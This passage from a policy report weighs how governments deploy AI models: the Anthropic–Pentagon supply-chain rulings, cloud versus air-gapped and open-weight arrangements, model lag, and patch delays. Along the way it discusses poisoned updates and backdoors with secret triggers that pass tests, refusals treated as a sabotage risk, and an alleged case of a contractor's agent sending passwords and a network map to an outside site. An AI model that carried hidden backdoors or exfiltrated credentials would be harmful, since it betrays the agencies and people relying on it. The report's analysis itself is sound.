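Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't open, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon or a contractor. It can't see the prompts either. Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The ban on surveillance is a promise in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. To change the model, the company has to train a whole new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone installs it.

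The government changed its argument as the case went on. On 17 March Michael still said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions, and government lawyers eventually told the court that live access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The government now feared that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install an update, and that many other defence suppliers could do the same. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

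The technical account is undisputed only in the sense that the government offered no evidence against it. It came from sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives. Their description of a delivered model is still easy to believe, since weights on someone else's server don't change by themselves. The evidence about testing is weaker, because a backdoor with a secret trigger can pass realistic tests. That weakness would apply to any vendor's model, so it gave the Pentagon no special reason to exclude Anthropic's.

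Lin's legal decision depended on the word "adversary". The statute before her covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its risk assessment came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract, although its own rules assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

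Some of the government's actions were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

Lin cancelled the designation and blocked the wider bans. But she left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from someone else, and she did not decide whether Anthropic's two restrictions were sensible.

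### What the appeals court decided

On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

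Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based his reasoning on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. These had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. The ruling did not depend on any access after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out. Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", RedState reports, but thought the statute made motive irrelevant. He took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

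Claude's past refusals are real but provide little evidence about combat. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), they involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Lin described another case from 2025, in which some prompts failed when the US disease control agency, the CDC, used the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work. None of these requests appears to have concerned autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. For Katsas, however, it was enough that the Pentagon "reasonably feared", in words quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), that Anthropic might design the model to withhold some functions. He did not need proof that Claude Gov would fail in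 battle.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, PJ Media reports. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors would now presumptively reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

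The dissent has a strong point, because every supplier decides what its product will not do. A payroll program that blocks any payment above a set limit would fit the majority's definition. The statute does limit exclusion by requiring the head of the agency to find in writing that it is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. That limit is weaker than it looks, because the majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required steps beforehand as harmless.

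The two rulings are compatible. Lin decided that Anthropic was not a saboteur and had no live control over its delivered models. Katsas decided that limits trained into a model can count as a supply chain risk even when the supplier means well. He did not find that Anthropic could access a delivered model, and he did not overturn Lin's order, which still blocks the designation she struck down. The Pentagon may still exclude Claude under the 2018 act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would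 probably agree to rehear it.

Other agencies can learn from both rulings which powers a vendor keeps after delivery. An agency worried about vendor interference can largely prevent it by holding its own copy of the model. Isolation doesn't help an agency worried that the model will refuse requests, and it may rule out the quickest remedy, calling the vendor. Before accepting a model, the benefits office should test it on its most distressing files, such as those about violence, addiction and suicide, and count the refusals. It should also ask whether the contract allows anyone to retrain the model. A second model from another developer, or a caseworker with time to read the file, can handle the cases the model still refuses.

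### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified use. OpenAI said it also had limits, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, but it chose a different way to protect them. The models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. OpenAI would not put models on devices in the field, because a fully autonomous weapon would probably need a model on board. It said the cloud connection would let it check for itself that nobody crossed its limits.

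OpenAI thus kept several of the powers that Anthropic had given up. It can watch for misuse and change the filters without waiting for the Pentagon to install a new model, whereas Anthropic could only rely on its contract. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the customer, and OpenAI was describing its own contract, so both accounts deserve some skepticism.

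The comparison weakens the Pentagon's original argument. If officials mainly feared that a company might interfere during an operation, a service whose filters the company runs is a greater danger than a copy it can't reach. Officials could reply that trust in the supplier matters more than how the system is connected, and that OpenAI had accepted terms that Anthropic refused. That is a fair reason to prefer a supplier, but it gives no protection if the supplier later changes its mind or an intruder takes over its filters.

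A vendor that monitors use also creates a privacy problem for a benefits office, because its reviewers might read about a claimant's illness. The office should ask which prompts the vendor's staff can see, how long the vendor keeps them, and whether it can tighten a filter without notice.

### When a government orders the service to stop

Vendors also have to obey governments. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and those employed by the company. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

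Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It said the letter gave no details, and that the one demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known flaws that other public models could find. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

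A tax office that relied on Fable 5, whether American or foreign, would have been without it for 18 days because of a dispute in which it had no part. Some offices might not have known they were affected, since the National Law Review warns that a company's internal tools and automated agents may call a model without users' knowledge. An office can find these hidden links by listing every program that sends text to an outside model, including programs inside software it buys.

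A copy already inside an air gap would have kept running, but an order that applies to people as well as networks can still affect it. If the office's only technician were a foreign national, she might not be allowed to work on the model. The vendor might also be unable to send a foreign engineer or deliver the next version.

An agency's own government can also cut off its access to an AI model, even if the agency has denied foreign vendors the power to do so. On the afternoon of 27 February 2026, when President Trump announced the ban on Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration told agencies that USAi, a shared federal AI platform, would suspend all Claude models immediately. The federal personnel office blocked access at once. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how long it can take to replace a model in an orderly way in systems that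 depend on it.

The case that most worried European governments began in February 2025, when the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. That May, the press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court. Outsiders can't easily tell who cut off Khan's access, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The possibility of losing service was enough to justify the move for a public body in that position.

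### National clouds, air-gapped copies and open models

One response is a national cloud, in which a domestic company runs the data centres and employs the staff. Some of these clouds use foreign software. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's cloud technology. Google has no administrators inside the service whom the US government could order to turn it off. But S3NS still needs Google's updates, so if the US banned their export, the service would keep working but become less secure as its software aged.

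Germany's armed forces chose a stricter version. In 2025 their IT company, BWI, ordered a Google cloud that runs inside an air gap. The air gap removes nearly all of the foreign vendor's power over the running system, and it suits a military that can afford its own data centres and engineers. A benefits office could get similar protection only by sharing the cost with other agencies. The customer still depends on the vendor for new versions, which matters more for AI than for email because models improve so quickly.

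The third response is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone. No vendor can see how the office uses it or recall a file already on the office's disks. An office with the skill can also train the model further to reduce refusals, although it should then repeat its acceptance tests. However, nobody is obliged to repair the model, and the developer may keep its next one private. The origin of the weights still matters. If a government leaves an American service to avoid Washington's orders and picks a Chinese model because it is the strongest available, it exchanges the risk of losing service for the risk of behaviour that someone else has trained into the model.

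| Arrangement | What a foreign government could stop | What the user country has to do for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's connected service | Everything, at once | Very little |
| National cloud with foreign software | Updates and expert support | Run the data centres |
| Air-gapped copy of a foreign cloud | Updates and expert support | Run the data centres and carry in every change |
| Open-weight model on domestic machines | Future versions, and perhaps new chips | Everything, including repairs |

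The benefits office is unlikely to build any of these alone, but it can use its contract to reduce the damage from a sudden loss of service. It can ask for several months' notice before the vendor retires a model, and for the right to keep running a delivered copy after the contract ends. A vendor can't promise to disobey an export order, so the office also needs a fallback. It could keep a smaller open-weight model on its own server, test it on the same settled claims as the main one, and have caseworkers use it for one day every few months. Those days would show whether letters still go out on time without the main assistant.

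## Estimating the capability lost through isolation

A fallback model is usually less capable than the model it replaces. The main model on an isolated network is often less capable too, because it tends to be older than the one the public uses, can't search the web, and runs on whatever chips the agency has bought. An agency needs rough estimates of these losses before it can decide whether isolation is worth them.

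### How long new models take to arrive

Model lag is the time between a model's public release and its availability on an isolated government network. The lag was long at first. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Microsoft had it running on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies by 7 May 2024, nearly 14 months later. A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to operate fully separated from the internet (Manson 2024, Bloomberg).

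The table below includes connected government clouds because many agencies get their models there. Brackets show the time since public release. A dash means the table gives no date, though the vendor may have delivered the model without announcing it.

| Model | Public release | Government-approved cloud | Secret or Top Secret network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | – | Top Secret: 7 May 2024 (14 months) |
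| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Azure: Aug–Sept 2024 (3–4 months) | Top Secret: 16 Jan 2025 (8 months) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 Oct 2024 | – | Top Secret: 13 Jan 2025 (83 days) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | AWS: 10 July 2025 (136 days) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | AWS: 10 Nov 2025 (42 days) | Secret: 22 Nov 2025 (54 days) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | – | Both: 15 Jan 2026 (35 days) |
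| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | AWS: by 23 July 2026 (23 days) | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise: 4 Aug (26 days); AWS: 24 Aug (46 days); Azure: 9 Sept (62 days) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 (limited access) | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | – | – |

The wait for new models on government clouds has become much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 136 days to reach Amazon's GovCloud, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 42. These figures use the commercial launch dates in AWS News Feed's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now in Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud* (2025) and the GovCloud dates from AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) and AWS (2025). Claude Sonnet 5 became available to Amazon's commercial customers on 30 June 2026, according to AWS (2026), and AWSInsider (2026) reported its arrival in GovCloud on 23 July. The wait also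 shortened on classified networks. In January 2025, Microsoft's Top Secret cloud offered a model that FedScoop identifies as GPT-4o, which had been released eight months earlier. A year later, GPT-5.2 reached both the Secret and the Top Secret clouds in 35 days, based on the date of Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026).

The air gap may account for little of the remaining delay. GPT-5.2 reached an air-gapped cloud faster than GPT-5.6 reached Azure Government, which is unclassified and has no air gap. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 for Azure Government 62 days after the public release, which Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) covered. Amazon took 46 days and offered only the two smaller versions, not the flagship, Sol, according to AWS's *OpenAI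 GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that agencies could get GPT-5.6 after 26 days through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has FedRAMP approval. Because the waits differed for the same family of models, approvals and the vendors' own priorities probably matter more than the air gap. An agency that moves from an air-gapped system to a government cloud may therefore not get newer models.

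Model lag also leaves out how long a model stays in use after it arrives. If a new model arrives every I months, each one L months after its public release, the average age of the model in use is L + I/2 months. With a one-month lag, the average age is two months if models arrive every two months, and six months if they arrive every ten.

Microsoft's classified clouds may be closer to the second case. Sanfilippo's (2024) guide to Azure Government, updated in August 2026, still lists GPT-5.2 as the model on the Secret and Top Secret clouds. He warns that the arrival of services in Azure Government isn't "entirely predictable or assured". GPT-5.2 was 11 months old when Microsoft (2026) opened GPT-6.2 Astra to commercial customers on 17 November.

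Vendors' announcements can understate or overstate how far classified systems lag behind commercial ones. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February 2026 that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, a month after Microsoft had announced GPT-5.2 for them. A cloud can offer a model that a department has no agreement to use, and OpenAI told Axios that classified work would require a new or modified agreement. By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and military users of Palantir's Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, Emil Michael said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael didn't say which versions, so the lag on that system could be much shorter than the published dates imply. He had also led the Pentagon's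 side of the dispute with Anthropic, so his comparison of the two models needs some caution.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 sets a goal of "AI model parity". Under the memo, the department's AI office is to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* calls this a mandate.

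There is little public evidence that the Pentagon meets the 30-day target. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI later promised ChatGPT for early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Two 2026 arrivals in the table beat 30 days, but neither shows the Pentagon meeting the target. Claude Sonnet 5 comes from a company that the Pentagon has excluded, and GPT-5.6 arrived on a FedRAMP service outside the military's own networks.

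The target also limits the time for the supply-chain audit. Thirty days include about 21 working days, and the benefits office's acceptance check would take about eight of them for a routine update. For a payments or intelligence system, where a laboratory should also inspect the weights, the office would probably have to cut the inspection short to meet the target.

Frequent releases add to the work. GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within 131 days. An office that tested each for eight working days would spend about a quarter of that period's working days on acceptance tests, so skipping a release is often sensible.

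### Turning months into capability

Benchmarks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, allow a rough conversion from a model's lag in months to the length of task it can handle. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. If the doubling time is D months, a model that is M months behind can handle tasks about 1/2^(M/D) as long as the newest model can.

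| Case | Months behind | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on arrival in the Secret cloud | 1.2 | 1.1 times shorter | 1.2 times shorter |
| GPT-5.6 on arrival in Azure Government | 2.0 | 1.2 times shorter | 1.4 times shorter |
| GPT-5.2 when GPT-6.2 Astra came out | 11.2 | 3 times shorter | 7 times shorter |
| GPT-4 on arrival in the Top Secret cloud | 13.8 | 4 times shorter | 11 times shorter |

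An agency therefore loses little capability from a lag of a month or two, but a lot from a lag of a year. The conversion assumes that progress is smooth and that the vendor supplies its best model, so an agency that gets only the smaller versions is further behind than the length of its lag suggests.

How much the loss matters depends on the work. A caseworker might need 20 minutes to write a housing letter. In early 2026, METR estimated that GPT-5.2 could complete tasks that take an expert roughly six hours, with a 50% success rate, so a 20-minute task is well within the range of even an 11-month-old model. But the office needs the letter to be right nearly every time, so it should compare old and new models on its own settled claims. It may find that they differ by a percentage point or two. A team that writes software or hunts for intruders would notice a threefold difference every day.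 Hostile states' hackers have no such lag, since they can use a commercial model the week it comes out.

### Losing search, tools and fresh data

A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That is a twelvefold difference, although GenAI.mil is not air-gapped. The official complained that other programs couldn't call GenAI.mil automatically, that it had no access to the inbox, and that the official couldn't build agents on it, but didn't mention the age of the models. Users do build agents on the platform, so the official presumably meant agents that work across other systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it suggests that missing connections can reduce capability more than using models a few months behind the latest.

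Two sets of scores that OpenAI published in 2025 help show how much web search improves a model's answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with obscure answers, GPT-4o got about 38% right by itself, and a version with web search got 90%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, GPT-5.2 scored 34.5% without tools and 45.5% when it could search the web and run code. A model can still run code on an isolated network, so the loss of search explains only part of that 11-point difference.

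Search therefore helps most when the answer is a fact that the model never learned, and less when the reasoning is the hard part. A benefits office mostly needs facts from its own rulebook and case files, which retrieval can supply inside an air gap. If staff carry in a new rulebook every week, the office's copy is on average three and a half days old, which is harmless when rule changes come with months of notice. A foreign ministry following a coup needs this morning's news, and a data diode that brings in selected sites every hour would serve it far better than a disk carried in by hand. Neither method allows a web search that nobody anticipated. However, losing the open web closes one route by which hidden instructions could reach the model.

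The tools around a model can arrive later than the model does. Amazon launched Bedrock, its service for running AI models, in its Top Secret cloud without the tools commercial customers had for searching their own documents and building agents. AWS promised both for later in *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Microsoft brought its agent service to Azure Government in September 2026, nearly 16 months after it opened an earlier version to commercial customers. The contractor Ron Wilcom, writing for Federal News Network, calls this the "parity gap" and warns that agencies may fall back on older tools or improvise workarounds in the meantime.

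### Running an open-weight model

An agency can avoid waiting for a vendor by downloading an open-weight model on the day it appears. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. With another three weeks for a first acceptance test, an agency with capable staff could run a model less than four months behind the frontier. By comparison, the newest model that Microsoft has named for its classified clouds was 11 months old in November 2026.

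That comparison overstates how well open models would serve some agencies, because they can't or won't use the Chinese ones. Agencies that insist on American models have fewer to choose from. Agencies may also wait longer than necessary if they rely on a cloud company to host an open model. OpenAI published the weights of its GPT OSS models on 5 August 2025, and anyone could download them that day. AWS added them to Bedrock in GovCloud on 29 April 2026, almost nine months later, along with four of Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to its *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

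Several companies now sell open models packaged for isolated networks. In June 2026 Palantir, which makes data software for governments, announced a system for running Nemotron models inside air gaps. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), agencies can train the models further on their own data and keep the resulting weights. This suits an office that wants a model to learn its forms and vocabulary. The companies' claims are about control and cost, and Mitchell reports no test of how well the finished models perform.

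BigBear.ai, a defence contractor, offers a device that works up to Top Secret level. ExecutiveBiz reports that connected users can reach a broad catalogue of cloud models, while users without a connection get the platform's core functions from models stored locally.

Isolated systems can sometimes run closed models as well as open ones. The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reports that Indian public bodies can run Google's Gemini on their own infrastructure with no connection to the public internet.

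### Memory and idle hours

A model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory on AI chips, and the chips need more memory for the conversations in progress. Microsoft added Nvidia's H200 chip to its Secret and Top Secret clouds in December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government*, more than a year after Nvidia began to ship it. Each H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight. Eight chips hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for conversations. If each open conversation took two gigabytes, an eight-chip server could hold at most 64 at once, enough for an office of 50 caseworkers but not for a large department.

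Storing each number in two bytes would double the size of the weights and take 15 chips. Using half a byte would cut the count to four, but would reduce quality somewhat and require another round of tests. A model of 120 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT OSS model, would fit on one chip at one byte each. A frontier model can therefore require a rack of equipment, while a modest one can run on a single machine.

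The machine also costs money when nobody is using it. A week has 168 hours, so a private server that staff use for 40 of them is idle 76% of the time, and each hour of use costs 168/40 = 4.2 times as much as it would on a server in constant use. If an eight-chip server costs the office $120,000 a year, including purchase, power and maintenance, each hour of use costs about $58 at 40 hours a week, compared with about $14 in constant use.

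The factor of 4.2 assumes that the alternative is never idle, but even a cloud company's chips sometimes are. If the company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, the office's cost per hour of use is about 2.5 times the company's. The office's own server may also sit idle for part of the working day, because caseworkers don't all ask questions all day. If it is busy for only a quarter of office hours, the factor rises from 4.2 to almost 17.

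The office can lower its costs by running jobs on the server overnight, such as reading the day's scanned letters, rebuilding the search index or testing the next model version. Another 40 hours of useful work a week would halve the factor to 2.1. Sharing the server with neighbouring offices would use some of the quiet minutes during the day, but would leave it idle at night because the offices all work the same hours. A backup server would double the bill.

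### Staff who turn to public tools

If the approved assistant is slow or weak, some staff will use another one. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, including uploading sensitive information to public services. Both surveys asked mainly about workplaces in general, and Microsoft sells the approved alternative, so the rate in a benefits office could be lower. If ten of the 50 caseworkers each pasted one claimant's letter a day into a public chatbot, about 2,200 letters a year would leave the office despite the air gap around the official assistant.

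An alleged case at the Pentagon shows how much further an agent could take this. In October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code agent, which writes and runs software, to a Defense Department system that several intelligence agencies use. The contractor's login reportedly gave the agent administrator rights for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the Pentagon's unclassified network to an outside website, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the data, and the contractor's motive is unknown. The system was on a connected network, and an air gap would have kept the agent out.

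In an isolated office, the more likely leak is a caseworker who photographs a screen or retypes a letter at home, and firewall logs won't show either. The official who praised Claude to Vincent didn't make clear whether government work was going into the private account, so a manager who overheard the remark would need to ask. A connected, approved assistant for work that involves no personal data would remove much of the temptation, and the isolated assistant could then be reserved for case files.

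### When the isolated system is the more useful one

Capability also depends on the data a model can access. If the office may not send a claimant's file to the newest public model, that model can explain the housing rule but can't determine whether she keeps her supplement. An older model inside the air gap can, because it has access to her file.

Suppose a connected assistant answers 95% of general questions correctly and none that depend on restricted records, while an isolated, older one answers 85% of both kinds. The isolated assistant answers more questions correctly overall once more than about 11% of them depend on restricted records, since 95% of the remaining 89% is about 85%. Most questions in a benefits office depend on such records, as do nearly all the important ones in an intelligence agency. AWS promotes its Top Secret service partly on this basis, saying that agencies can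 combine a model with their own mission databases. The Pentagon is preparing more of its data for such use. Department of War (2026) told the armed services to deliver catalogues of their data, at every classification level, within 30 days.

*Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), makes a broader case for air-gapped AI in defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. It cites the leak of Samsung source code through ChatGPT and notes that cloud providers can see everything their customers ask. It also lists prompt injection as a risk of cloud models, but an air gap doesn't remove that risk.

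An isolated system's data advantage comes from permission to use the records, which an agency can sometimes get without an air gap. If a government cloud with the right certification can hold a benefits office's case files, the office can use a newer model with them. Agencies handling Top Secret data have no connected alternative, so their choice is between the older model and no model.

Access to sensitive records is also of little use if the records are poor. Wilcom describes an analyst who asks about missiles when the system has mostly indexed documents about tanks. The analyst will get bad answers and stop trusting the tool, and the project will quietly fail. Before an agency counts its private data as a reason to isolate, it should check whether the assistant can find the right document for a sample of real questions.

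## Estimating the delay isolation adds to repairs and emergencies

Isolation delays repairs as well as new models. When researchers find a flaw in the software that runs the benefits office's assistant, staff have to carry the patch across the air gap on a disk. Until they do, anyone who can reach the server may be able to exploit the flaw. Isolation also affects what the office can do in an emergency. It sometimes helps, because a system that needs nothing from outside keeps working when outside services fail.

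### How a repair reaches the office

Software makers usually publish a flaw and its patch together. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions to work out what the patch fixes. Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using AI for this, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story. Attackers can therefore start work on the day of release, even if an office hasn't heard of the patch.

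If the office rents its assistant from a cloud company, the company installs the patch for it. If the office runs its own connected server, a technician can download the patch the same day, try it on a spare machine and install it on the main server by day 3. Most organisations are much slower. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, with a median time of 43 days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* takes these figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

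Suppose the air-gapped office carries in patches once a month and restarts its servers only at weekends. The times below are rough planning estimates.

| Step | Longest time | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the monthly disk | 30 days | 15 days |
| Download, check the signature, scan and approve | 2 days | 2 days |
| Test on a spare machine inside the gap | 5 days | 5 days |
| Wait for a weekend when the server can restart | 7 days | 3.5 days |
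| Install and check | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 45 days | 26.5 days |

Waiting accounts for 37 of the 45 days. Much of the delay that people blame on air gaps comes from scheduling. An office that sent someone out with a disk on the day of release and restarted the server as soon as the tests ended could finish in eight days and keep the system just as isolated.

An air-gapped office takes longer to put a corrected model into use than a software patch. If the vendor finds that its model misreads one kind of housing rule, it can replace the model overnight on its own service. The air-gapped office has to wait for the disk and then spend about eight working days on its acceptance test, so the correction could take six weeks. Meanwhile, without anything from outside, the office can return to the previous version or have caseworkers check every letter that applies the rule.

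### How soon attackers use a flaw

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly found to be using in the first half of 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws. For 23% of them, the earliest evidence of an attack came on or before the day the flaw became public. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

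The security company Mandiant's estimate looks much more alarming: in 2025, attackers used a flaw on average seven days before the patch, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). Flaws that attackers exploited long before anyone else knew of them can pull the average below zero while the median stays at several weeks. An official planning for ordinary flaws should use the median, but the early quarter matters more to an agency that a foreign state is targeting, since states are among the most likely to hold exploits that nobody else has.

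The AI server needs patches too. Garrity's count includes 28 flaws in AI products, such as tools for building models and running agents. Intruders who attacked one of these products, LangFlow, collected passwords and keys and tried to move to other machines.

A recent case shows how little time a connected office may have to protect itself. In August 2026 researchers using AI found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, that could let a stranger take over a web server. The researchers planned to announce the flaws with the patches on 21 October. Somebody leaked details a day early, and Amazon later found that its decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts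 within two hours of the announcement. Some French public bodies and the Dutch national cyber security centre took their websites offline until they could install the patches.

Attempts are much more common than break-ins, however. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that two days after the release, CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attacks, because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each server's version and software. That gave defenders some time, but nearly a week after the patches came out, only about a quarter of the PHP services that report their version had a fixed one, according to Censys scan data cited in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The true share may be higher, because some Linux systems receive the fix without a new version number.

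### What AI has done to the number of patches

Microsoft fixed 112 flaws in January 2026 and 1,411 in October, according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026). The October total exceeded that for all of 2025. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI, including an in-house system that uses several models to search its code for flaws and then passes the results to engineers. For November, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 fixes, while IT之家 gives 1,235 because it includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser.

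A system 45 days behind now lacks far more patches than it used to. Microsoft releases about 1,800 fixes in 45 days at the average rate of September to November 2026, compared with about 150 at the 2025 rate. No office runs every Microsoft product, but fixes for the products it does run have also increased roughly twelvefold. Testing has become a burden even for connected organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Socura in which 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or taken holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly release.

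Attackers use very few of these flaws. An executive at Ivanti, which sells patching software, told Krebs on Security that CISA had added 217 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 across all vendors to its list, or about one in 440. So far, attackers have used AI-found flaws at about the same rate as flaws overall. Of the 1,061 that Garrity could trace to AI tools, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest", but notes that attacks often come to light long after a flaw does.

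Although few patches are urgent, an isolated office has reason to install the rest. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said that AI lets attackers combine several seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack (Harper, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). A backlog of 1,800 minor flaws offers many more combinations than a backlog of 150. The sensible course is to carry in the few urgent patches at once and never skip the monthly disk.

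### The deadlines governments set

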